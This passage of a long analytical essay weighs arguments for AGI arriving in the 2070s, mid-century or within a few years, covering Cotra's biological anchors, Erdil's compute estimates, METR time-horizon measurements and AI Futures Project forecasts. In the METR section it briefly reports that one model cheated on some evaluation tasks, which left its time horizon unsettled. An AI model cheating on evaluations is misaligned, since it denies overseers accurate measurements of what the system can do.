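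The survey question covered only whether one route to AGI would work, not when AGI would arrive or how soon somebody might find another route. The 76 percent therefore does not show that three quarters of AI researchers thought AGI was far away, though people sometimes cite it that way. A respondent could doubt that scaling is enough and still expect the missing idea in 2030. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, which is consistent with the later result. It is also unclear what counted as a "current approach" in early 2025, when companies were already adding new kinds of training to their largest models.

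A better test of this argument is to take the missing abilities one at a time, starting with learning from few examples. People pick up a new physical skill, such as operating an unfamiliar machine, within tens of hours. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023), Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that self-driving cars have learned more slowly than teenagers, even though companies have sent fleets over millions of miles. The obvious reply is that only one machine has to learn, because anyone can then copy it. A critic of the paper added that 10,000 copies learning in parallel should cut the time at least tenfold.

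Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answer that parallel practice works best when a computer can simulate the task and score the result, as it can with the board game Go. Simulating and scoring driving are both expensive. One of the two could not imagine a program becoming the world's best swimming teacher by practicing on thousands of children, but suggested that it could first become excellent at AI research, then at many other tasks, and finally apply what it had learned to teaching children. If that works, slow learning will make progress slower and more expensive but won't stop it.

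Learning on the job, which researchers call continual learning, looked like a harder barrier. A worker gets better at a job by doing it, while a model mostly starts each new task with what it knew after training. In the autumn of 2025 prominent skeptics argued that AI agents would not be able to do significant jobs without this ability or some other major change in design. Wiblin reports that within about two months agents were good enough for programmers to hand them whole projects, although as far as Wiblin could tell nobody had made any progress on continual learning. More data, more compute and more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) had made each step less likely to go wrong. Continual learning may still be necessary for a whole job, and models do much worse at messy real-world work than at tidy tasks. But a forecast that assumed useful agents would have to wait for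 continual learning would have been wrong.

The claim that models cannot handle anything new has also become less convincing, at least in mathematics. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The proof used a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. Wiblin describes the method as a patient search through known tools and says most human mathematicians work the same way.

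The most durable of these objections concerns physical skill. Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI relies on Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are easy for people, such as handling objects, are hard for machines, and vice versa. In the debate in *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil argues from evolution that some of the abilities people find easy are deeply complex, and that mathematics and coding will prove to be the easier part. This objection matters a great deal for a bet about every task or every occupation, but hardly at all for LEAP's definition of AGI, which excludes physical work.

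Even if all four abilities are still missing, forecasters have to estimate how long they will take to develop. Muehlhauser found in 2016 that people who listed missing abilities relied on little more than intuition to turn the list into a number of years, and that the number was only a lower bound. Muehlhauser did the same, and was confident that human-level AI would not arrive within ten years, which proved right. Muehlhauser also gave a 70 percent chance that it was between 10 and 120 years away, or between 2026 and 2136.

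Muehlhauser also suspected that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to name a date 10 to 50 years off, because a sooner date seems implausible when nobody can see a path and a later one seems overconfident without a specific obstacle in mind. From the end of 2026, the 2070 to 2075 window is 44 to 49 years away, at the far end of that range, so some people who name it may mean only that AGI is a long way off. Those who follow AI most closely now use "long" for a much shorter time. Wiblin describes the slow side of the argument within the industry as people who think superintelligence is 15, 20 or 25 years away, which means no later than about 2051.

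### Ten things that all have to go right

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders identified ten events that must all happen for "transformative AGI" to arrive by 2043. Transformative AGI here means AI that can do nearly any human task at or below the cost of human labor. They estimated the chance of each event, assuming the earlier ones had already happened.

| Event | Chance |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
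| AGIs can learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself causes no long delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% |

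The ten figures multiply to 0.4 percent. The argument is persuasive because only one of them looks especially pessimistic. It is also useful for people who picture a single path to AGI and forget how many things could block it.

Critics of such calculations often say that the steps are linked. The commenter who raised parallel learning gave the example of adding five random numbers, each as likely to fall above its average as below it. The sum has an even chance of exceeding its own average, but someone who assumes that all five numbers must exceed theirs would put the chance at 1 in 32. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they made each estimate conditional on the earlier ones, and they are right that multiplying such estimates is valid.

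The example also shows that the steps may not all be necessary, a problem that conditional estimates do not fix. One very large number can make up for four small ones. Similarly, much better algorithms could make up for scarce chips, and AI that is good at research could design the robots. The commenter later conceded that the cost estimate allows for algorithms far more efficient than the brain, but the other steps remain mostly separate requirements.

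Multiplying many probabilities also magnifies small errors in each one. The typical step in the table has a chance of about 58 percent (the geometric mean). If that were 80 percent, the result would be 11 percent instead of 0.4, more than twenty times higher. At 90 percent, the result would be 35 percent. Few people could explain why a step like "cheap, capable robots" should get 58 percent rather than 80.

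The 16 percent estimate for cost, the lowest of all, now looks much too low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based it partly on how much computation the brain does, which, by the commenter's reading, they put at 1 to 10 million operations each time a synapse fires. The commenter objected that machines already matched people at many visual tasks with millions of times less computation than this implies. Evidence since 2023 seems to support the commenter. Wiblin cites an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, of the tasks that the evaluator METR uses to test models. On tasks that models complete, AI costs about 3 percent of what a person would, and the proportion has not risen as the tasks have grown longer. The tasks are mostly tidy software jobs, so this does not settle the cost of a machine that can do everything.

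If cost is no obstacle, the estimate rises from 0.4 percent to 2.5 percent. If the algorithms and fast learning are also granted, it rises to 10 percent. Robots and the expansion of chips and power matter for transforming the whole economy, but much less for LEAP's test of desk work. Without those two steps, the chance is 38 percent, and the only remaining obstacles are disasters, a delay caused by AI, and government intervention. More than three of the twenty years have already passed without any of these halting progress.

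The 2043 deadline also accounts for much of the low figure. As Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note, AGI developed in 2038 would have only about four years to learn nearly every human task. A 2075 deadline would remove that problem, give robots, chips and algorithms 32 more years to improve, and leave time for the world to recover from a war or a depression. Someone who accepts all ten estimates has a strong reason to bet against AGI by 2043, but can't tell from them whether 2055 or 2095 is the better guess.

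### Slow adoption, overestimated machines and regulation

In 2021 the forecaster Matthew Barnett argued that forecasts at the time overlooked three reasons to expect long timelines. Most technologies take decades after their invention to have a wide effect. People overestimate how general their latest machine is, as they did in the 1950s and 1960s when they thought that solving chess would matter far more than it did. And governments may slow AI down with regulation, as they did with nuclear power.

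The delay between invention and use matters greatly for a bet about jobs or economic growth, but not for one about what machines could do. Slow adoption could still delay invention by reducing research funding, because AI companies pay for part of their research out of sales. So far there is little sign of that. Anthropic's sales had reached an annual rate of $47 billion by May 2026, according to Wiblin, who thinks they may be growing faster than those of any industry of this size in history. Regulation could delay invention directly, because it can restrict research as well as sales, but no one knows how long such a delay would last.

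Barnett's point about generality is the most interesting of the three because it concerns the technology itself. A chess program could only play chess. Today one model can write software, work on open problems in mathematics and manage a shop, though not very well, so the comparison no longer fits neatly. A newer version of the worry does fit. Companies train models heavily on tasks that a computer can check automatically, such as coding. Whether that training also improves them at work that is harder to check is, according to Wiblin, among the biggest open questions. If it does not, models could remain mediocre managers for years after becoming superhuman programmers.

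Even if Barnett was right on all three points, they are only reasons to push back a forecast that has to be made on other grounds. One critic at the time thought they might add five years, which is far too little to move a forecast half a century away.

Barnett stayed doubtful for a while. In tweets from March 2022, Barnett objected that a leading forecast based on brain-sized computing power gave a high chance of transformative AI this century only because it assumed hardware and algorithms would keep improving fast for many decades. Karnofsky answers these tweets in *Replies to Ancient Tweets*. But in the later debate with Erdil, Barnett argued for the shorter timeline. The two were forecasting when annual US economic growth would pass 5 percent, presumably because of widespread AGI. Barnett's median was 2035 to 2040, and Erdil's was 2055 to 2060.

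That test already includes the time businesses take to adopt a technology and any regulatory obstacles, so Barnett evidently no longer expects those delays to take decades. His change of mind does not refute his original reasons, but people who use them to argue for a date in the 2070s cannot claim that he agrees. Even Erdil, who argued for the slower timeline, chose a date at least ten years before the window.

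### Later than 2100, or never

Others expect no human-level AI this century, or none at all. Davidson's central estimate is an 80 percent chance that AGI will not arrive by 2100, and his alternative settings give 65 to 95 percent. The LEAP experts, who could take the AI systems of 2026 into account, put that chance at 20 percent. Much of the difference must come from what Davidson deliberately left out of his method.

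In the strictest sense, "never" means that no machine could do the work. Davidson's low-end estimate gives this possibility an initial weight of 20 percent. The position is hard to defend because the human brain is a physical object that already does the work, so a skeptic has to name something in the brain that no machine could reproduce. The abilities usually listed, such as learning from few examples and handling objects, do not qualify, because machines can do both to some degree, though poorly.

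It is more plausible that people could build such a machine but never will. Muehlhauser's list of possible disruptions includes a collapse of society, a shortage of easy discoveries and a decision to stop because of safety concerns. Any of these could delay AGI for a long time, but a ban or a collapse would have to last forever to rule it out. The list also includes events that could bring AGI sooner, such as a neuroscience discovery that reveals how the brain produces general intelligence. "Never" could also be technically correct if the test sets a price limit and the machines always cost more than people.

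People who expect AGI in 2110 and people who expect it never to arrive would both bet against its arrival by the end of 2075. They would also bet against its arrival in the six years from 2070 through 2075, as would people who expect it in 2030.

### How someone could arrive at the 2070s

Most of the slow view's arguments are reasons to doubt an early date, and they don't show which later decade is likely. The argument from slow adoption comes closest to supporting the 2070s. If machines could do every job by 2043 and took three decades to spread, about as long as electricity took in American factories, they would transform the economy in 2073. But that supports only a bet about AI's economic effects, and it assumes a fairly optimistic date for the technology.

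A median in the 2070s can also come from mixing two forecasts. Suppose someone gives 70 percent weight to the LEAP experts' forecast, in which the chance of AGI reaches 60 percent by 2065 and 80 percent by 2100. They give the other 30 percent to Davidson's curve, to allow for how long hard problems can take. With straight lines between the known points, the combined chance passes 50 percent around 2074.

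Averaging the two forecasts is probably the most defensible way to reach a median in the 2070s, but it may count the field's slow history twice. Davidson's curve is a starting point, meant to be revised using evidence about the machines. The LEAP experts had that evidence and presumably knew the history too. Even under the averaged forecast, there is little reason to bet on 2070 to 2075, because AGI has less than a 3 percent chance of arriving in those years.

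## The case for mid-century

The researchers Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil reached dates between 2040 and 2060 by estimating how much computing power human-level AI would need. Cotra asked when a company could afford to train one human-level system, while Erdil asked when the world would have enough chips for AI to do all office work.

### The price of training something like a brain

Forecasts of AI based on the brain predate Cotra's work. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil put the brain's computing power at about 10¹⁶ operations a second, extrapolated the trend in chip performance and predicted human-level AI in 2029, as Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* recounts. But a computer as fast as a brain still needs a program to run, and training that program can take far more computation than running it. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft written at Open Philanthropy,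 tried to estimate how much computation the training would take. TAI stands for transformative AI, which Cotra defined in the interview *Forecasting transformative AI* as AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast.

Cotra started from a brain that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and guessed that a comparable machine would need ten times as many. Such a machine would have to learn from roughly 22 trillion examples. The total computation depends on how long the machine must act before it gets feedback. If it gets feedback every second, training takes 10¹⁶ × 2.2 × 10¹³, or about 2 × 10²⁹ operations. If feedback comes once a day, the total is 86,400 times larger, about 2 × 10³⁴. If it comes once a year, the total is about 7 × 10³⁶. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations.

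Nobody knew which length was right, so Cotra divided the probability among three ranges of lengths and added three cruder comparisons with biology, making six "biological anchors" in all.

| Anchor | What determines the amount of training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | Feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
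| Lifetime | The computation a brain does while a person grows up | 5% |
| Genome | A model with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation of all animal brains over evolutionary history | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent, Epoch AI explains, covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

Cotra then projected how large a training run someone could afford in each future year. Chips would get cheaper and companies would spend more. Better algorithms would get more out of each operation, which Cotra counted as extra computing power. The product of these three factors is called effective compute. Cotra expected spending to rise quickly at first and more slowly once training runs took a noticeable share of a large country's output.

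In Cotra's model, the chance of transformative AI by a given year is the probability that a company could afford the required computation by then. That chance passed 50 percent in about 2052, though secondary accounts give dates from 2050 to 2053. Cotra's personal forecast at the time was similar, reaching 60 percent around 2064. If the probability kept rising at that rate, about ten points in twelve years, roughly 5 percent would fall between 2070 and 2075.

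### One wrong input

In a simplified version of the model, the date depends heavily on the growth rate. Suppose the requirement was a trillion times the computation used for GPT-3. Closing that gap between 2020 and 2052 takes average growth in effective compute of about 2.4-fold a year. If algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year, as Cotra assumed, higher spending and cheaper chips must supply the remaining factor of 1.8. If algorithms instead improve threefold a year and nothing else changes, total growth rises to about 5.5-fold a year, and the gap closes in 2036.

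The actual figure was threefold, according to Alexander (2026) in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which draws on a report card by John Crox and data from Epoch AI. Cotra's estimates of spending and chip prices were close. She didn't account for companies training their models for longer, which made a smaller difference. Altogether, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year in this period, and it grew 10.7-fold.

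The algorithm estimate came mainly from one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra lowered this rate because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, but nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative system. This adjustment was in the wrong direction, because later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious gains, and matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

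In 2023 Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up its own development, and the median moved from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version, it gave 2030.

The method may also be at fault, because the number that proved wrong was a judgment call. A modeler in 2020 who got an answer of 2030 might well have found the date implausible and raised some other input. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, made the more technical criticism that Cotra had entered single values for algorithmic progress and chip prices instead of ranges. That made the results too certain, and they put less than a 10 percent chance on dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely.

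### Do the anchors mean anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach in an essay called "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines". *Biological anchors* (Alexander, 2022) summarizes his argument that engineers need not produce intelligence the way evolution did, so the amount of computation evolution used is a poor guide to how much they will need. Yudkowsky expected AGI to come from a change of method that nobody could predict. People could build an airplane in 1920 but not in 1900, and a forecast that assumes techniques improve steadily each year would not capture a change like that.

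Yudkowsky also thought that Cotra's dates were too late. If existing methods would not produce human-level AI until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then. This is a good argument against the 2070s too, because a new method can bring the date forward while the existing methods remain available. It fails only if existing methods can never produce human-level AI and the new method is also slow to arrive. Alexander judged that no change of method on that scale had occurred by early 2026. AI had improved mostly through the growth in computing power that Cotra described, but Yudkowsky had been right to expect an earlier date.

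The anchors themselves are easier to criticize. The evolution anchor, for instance, counts only nematode worms and treats all other animals as a rounding error. But the strangest anchors affect the forecast less than they seem to, because the very high and very low ones roughly cancel out. Alexander reports that keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized model that gets feedback after hours or days barely changes the result. In the simplified version above, lengthening the wait for feedback from a day to a year delays the date by only about seven years, less than half the effect of correcting the algorithms.

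The blogger Nostalgebraist objected, much as Barnett did, that the model mostly restated an assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper. Alexander replied that AI seems likely to arrive before the assumption matters. Nostalgebraist also remarked in passing that the algorithm forecast rested on very little, which turned out to be the important point.

Karnofsky accepted most of the specific criticisms and defended the weaker claim in his title, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He argued in *Forecasting transformative AI* that, even without the details, computing power will probably reach some of the model's more extreme requirements this century. That is a reason to doubt that human-level AI will never arrive, but it does not help anyone choose between 2045 and 2075.

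### Cotra's later dates

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median to 2040, with a 15 percent chance by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. She had been picturing a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She changed her forecast mainly because she now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems would soon produce the remaining capabilities. If people needed ten years to build an AI scientist, automated AI developers that made the field ten times faster would need one year.

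The lower bar also reduced the estimated compute needed for training. Cotra had expected long feedback times mainly because a system would have to learn how to pick up unfamiliar skills efficiently, which an AI that writes code for AI research might not need to do. Part of the move from 2052 to 2040 therefore reflects a different milestone, so the new date does not directly apply to a bet whose test is "every job."

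One reader of the *Two-year update* noticed that the probability rose by 3.75 points a year from 2036 to 2040 and then by only one point a year. Cotra replied that companies could not keep increasing their training budgets so quickly once they were spending tens of billions of dollars. The reader agreed, but said nobody could be sure the slowdown would start around 2040. Even if the probability rose by one point a year after 2050, the 2070 to 2075 window would get only 6 percent. Cotra's reasoning implies less, since spending would be growing more slowly by then.

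Cotra, who now works at METR, has since moved much further from mid-century. In early 2026, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she gave a 10 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year and thought it much more likely within three to five years. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* she says AI will more likely than not be "self-sufficient" within ten years, meaning that it could run its own mines, power plants and chip factories if every human died. That is a far harder test than office work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calls METR's November findings on Anthropic the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. The subtitle mentions superintelligence within a year, but as a naive extrapolation, not her median.

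### Enough chips to do everyone's work

Erdil's argument does not depend on the cost of training. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work, or roughly 2045, and a 30 percent chance of it happening within ten years. His later date of 2055 to 2060, from the debate with Barnett, was for rapid economic growth.

Erdil thought AI still lacked the ability to act over long periods, keep track of a lot of material, and work with images and sound as well as text. He expected these abilities to take a lot of computation. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but he put their advantage at about a thousandfold in translation and less than tenfold in multi-step online research. If this pattern held, AI would have little or no advantage in the last tasks it learned. Erdil therefore assumed that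 automating all remote work would take at least as much computation as the brains of the people now doing it.

Erdil used, as a rough marker, the point at which AI chips could match all human brains in computing power. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, eight billion brains perform about 8 × 10²⁴. At the end of 2024, all of NVIDIA's data-center chips together could perform about 4 × 10²¹, or one two-thousandth as much. Erdil calculated that if chips kept improving at their recent rate and the world spent $10 trillion a year on them, AI would have about 10²⁶ operations a second in 20 years, roughly ten times the human total.

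An obvious objection is that AI has advantages a brain lacks. A company can train a model once, run thousands of copies, and use them to replace its most productive people first. Erdil replied that AI already had these advantages in 2025 and still earned only about $10,000 a year for each top-end chip, which was close to the world's economic output per person and had not risen since ChatGPT appeared. But revenue also depends on competition and on how quickly customers adopt a product, so it is a poor measure of how much computation a task needs. Wiblin cites evidence that AI completes software tasks at about 3 percent of the human cost, which suggests that Erdil was too pessimistic about at least that kind of work.

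Erdil also estimated a date from NVIDIA's revenue. He estimated that people earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide for work they could do from home. If NVIDIA's revenue kept growing at a constant percentage rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 its annualized revenue had risen by a roughly constant $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take about 250 years. Erdil considered this far too slow and chose a path in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30 percent each time revenue doubles. His precedent was internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since.

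### Why Erdil doubted a software-only acceleration

Many people who predict earlier dates expect AI to take over AI research and then improve itself rapidly on the chips that already exist. Erdil gave this little weight. A researcher's job involves much more than writing code, so he did not expect AI to automate it long before other office jobs. Researchers also need chips for experiments, and a million extra researchers would soon be waiting for chips. Finally, many of the best algorithms work only at large scale, so people may not be able to discover or use them without more computing power. He admitted that these arguments were not very strong. He saw about a 10 percent chance that, sometime in the next decade, algorithms would improve ten times faster for several months while the stock of chips no more than doubled.

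METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI. That is far short of tenfold, but it fits poorly with Erdil's view, since he had expected no substantial acceleration until AI had automated much of the economy. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) concludes that the finding rules out the strongest claims about a shortage of chips for experiments. A shortage could still appear later, and Davidson still takes seriously the possibility that better algorithms will depend on ever larger training runs.

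### What would move these dates to the 2070s

If effective compute has grown about tenfold a year since 2020, it has already covered about six of the twelve factors of ten in the simplified version of Cotra's model. For the remaining six to take until 2070 to 2075, growth would have to drop immediately to about 1.3-fold a year. Cotra assumed that rate for improvements in algorithms alone, so increased spending and falling chip prices would have to stop contributing. If Cotra also underestimated the compute required by a factor of a million, growth would only have to slow to an average of 1.8-fold a year to put the date in 2072.

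Erdil's chip argument would need a similarly large change to give a median between 2070 and 2075. Suppose the world keeps spending $10 trillion a year on computation after 2045, and a dollar buys 30 percent more each year. By 2072 it would have over a thousand times as much computing power as in Erdil's 2045 estimate. A median in that window would therefore mean that AI needs about ten thousand times as much computation as all human brains combined, whereas Erdil starts by assuming that it needs roughly the same amount.

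Erdil's revenue argument can much more easily give a date in the 2070s. If AI companies' sales start at $100 billion in 2025, take a year to double, and then grow at a rate that falls by 22 percent with each doubling, they reach $20 trillion in 2045. With his 30 percent, the date is 2058, well after his stated median, and with 35 percent it is 2073. Nobody can predict a young industry's slowdown to within five percentage points, so the revenue trend is little help in choosing between 2045 and 2073. So far, though, sales growth shows little sign of slowing that much.

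A test that includes physical work could also move the date. In the conversation with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives a median of 50 years for self-sufficient AI, close to the end of the window. He thinks robots lack sensitive hands and the durability of a human body, and that going from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable machines would take another 10 to 20 years. Much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory also exists only in its workers' heads. Cotra answers that software limits robots more than their bodies do, and that companies will train AI on factory work because it is profitable.

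## The case for the next few years

Forecasters who expect human-level AI within a few years mostly start from what AI systems can already do and how fast they are improving, whereas Cotra and Erdil started from the computing power it would need. Like Cotra in 2022, these forecasters expect automated AI research to supply whatever abilities are still missing. They think such automation is close because models can finish increasingly long software tasks, and much of the work at an AI company is software. AI would first take over the programming at these companies, then the harder job of deciding what to try next.

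The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, has a name for each stage. An "automated coder" exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists once the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without it. "Top-expert-dominating AI" matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Only this last stage is close to LEAP's definition of AGI, though it requires more skill and sets no price limit. Many of the group's published dates are for automated coders, so they are too early to use as dates for AGI.

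### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known evidence for the first stage is a METR chart. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure behind it, the 50 percent time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. When the model succeeds, it is usually several times faster than that person.

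To time the tasks, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model and try to finish quickly. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the official time for most tasks is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so successes in one hour and four hours give a time of two hours. The model then tries each task six times.

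METR next fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. If *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes people *t* hours, and *h* is the 50 percent horizon, the curve is:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* × log(*h* / *t*)

The number *β* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 1, the odds of success are *h*/*t*. A model with a 50 percent horizon of four hours then has odds of 4 to 1 on a one-hour task, so its 80 percent horizon is one hour. Its 99 percent horizon would be under two and a half minutes. METR does not publish 99 percent horizons, because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

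A model with a two-hour horizon may have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR also chose tasks that are self-contained, have clear goals, and can be scored by a computer. Most real work depends on earlier conversations or on knowing a company's code, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in two hours. Models' scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth from very different starting levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

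The longest tasks are the weakest part of the measurement. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the times for the rest. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable on this set. It also could not settle on a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 because the model had cheated on some tasks, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

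### Extending the trend

*Time Horizon 1.1* found that the 50 percent horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These rates depend on the choice of tasks, and METR's older set gave 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. Even people who follow the chart closely have underestimated the growth. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra explains that her median forecast in January 2026 for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and that she gave a 20 percent chance that it would exceed about 40 hours.

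In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the new set includes much longer tasks, that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. OpenAI released that model in September, so on the new tasks the horizon reached Cotra's 40 hours four months early.

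A 40-hour horizon has to double about 2.1 times to reach a working month of 167 hours. But 40 hours is presumably a 50 percent horizon, METR's usual headline figure, and an employer would want more reliable work. The second row of the table therefore assumes an 80 percent horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026, which has to double 5.75 times.

| Starting point | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 24 months |
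|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours in September 2026, 50% success | May 2027 | November 2027 | October 2030 |
| 3.1 hours in May 2026, 80% success | April 2028 | September 2029 | Late 2037 |

Even in the last column, which assumes that progress immediately becomes about six times slower than in the first, AI can do month-long tasks decades before 2070. A month may be too easy a target, but even a task as long as a whole career, about 80,000 hours, is only 11 doublings from 40 hours. Those doublings would end in 2030 if each took four months, and in 2048 if each took two years. They would end between 2070 and 2075 only if each took more than four years. Someone who accepts METR's chart and still expects human-level AI in the 2070s must therefore think that the trend will nearly stop, or that the chart doesn't measure something a machine needs for human-level work.

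Errors in the starting value have only a small effect on the forecast dates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. A consistent error in those times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. At four months per doubling, that would move every date by about five months. The doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. METR may also have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. This possible bias remains untested and could change the doubling time itself.

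Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means part of the growth before 2025 was easier than it looked. But the leading models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, and growth has not slowed since. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in late 2025, and the horizon reached 40 hours by September 2026. That is 2.9 doublings in about nine months, though METR used different tasks for the two figures.

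### From "AI 2027" to the summer of 2026

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a scenario centered on an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly improves AI) in 2027. By then, Kokotajlo's median for the explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028, and some other authors had medians in the early 2030s, though readers often took the title as the group's forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading the scenario as roughly 80th percentile for speed. The authors kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year.

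The group's dates then became later before they became earlier again. The table gives their median dates for an automated coder.

| When they held the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mostly to METR's data. New models had continued the fast trend, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80 percent horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. Cutting the requirement to a third saves 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. The whole change was little more than a year, so a sizable part of it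 rests on his impression of a single model.

Nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. By August the group wanted a method that did not depend on guessing this, so Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, turned to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that the part above 1 grows exponentially.

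Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, with the part above 1 doubling every five months, and put the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. His own median was earlier because it also drew on other methods and considerations.

The present uplift is uncertain. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 in an internal survey, but people probably overestimate how much AI helps them. With a five-month doubling time, starting at 4 puts the date at September 2027 and starting at 1.04 puts it in spring 2030, so almost the whole disagreement about how useful AI is today moves the date by less than three years. The assumption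 of steady exponential growth matters far more, and the evidence for it covers only about a year.

The group also anchored its model to AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. These forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible.

Lifland's August forecast for an automated coder has a long tail. His median was January 2030, but his 90 percent date was October 2070, so he gave roughly a 10 percent chance that even this first stage would come later. Halstead's 90 percent date was 2050 and Kokotajlo's was 2030. Between his median and his 90 percent date, Lifland's curve rises by about one percentage point a year on average. Most of that rise probably comes early, so the curve would rise very little between 2070 and 2075.

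### The November forecast

On November 10, 2026, Lifland and colleagues published much earlier dates. Their main reason was METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. They calculated from this that AI alone was speeding up progress there 1.7-fold. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 percent chance of that much acceleration by November.

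All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher sometime in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. The LEAP experts, who answered in the spring, gave only about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039.

The November forecast combines several calculations of when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

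| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
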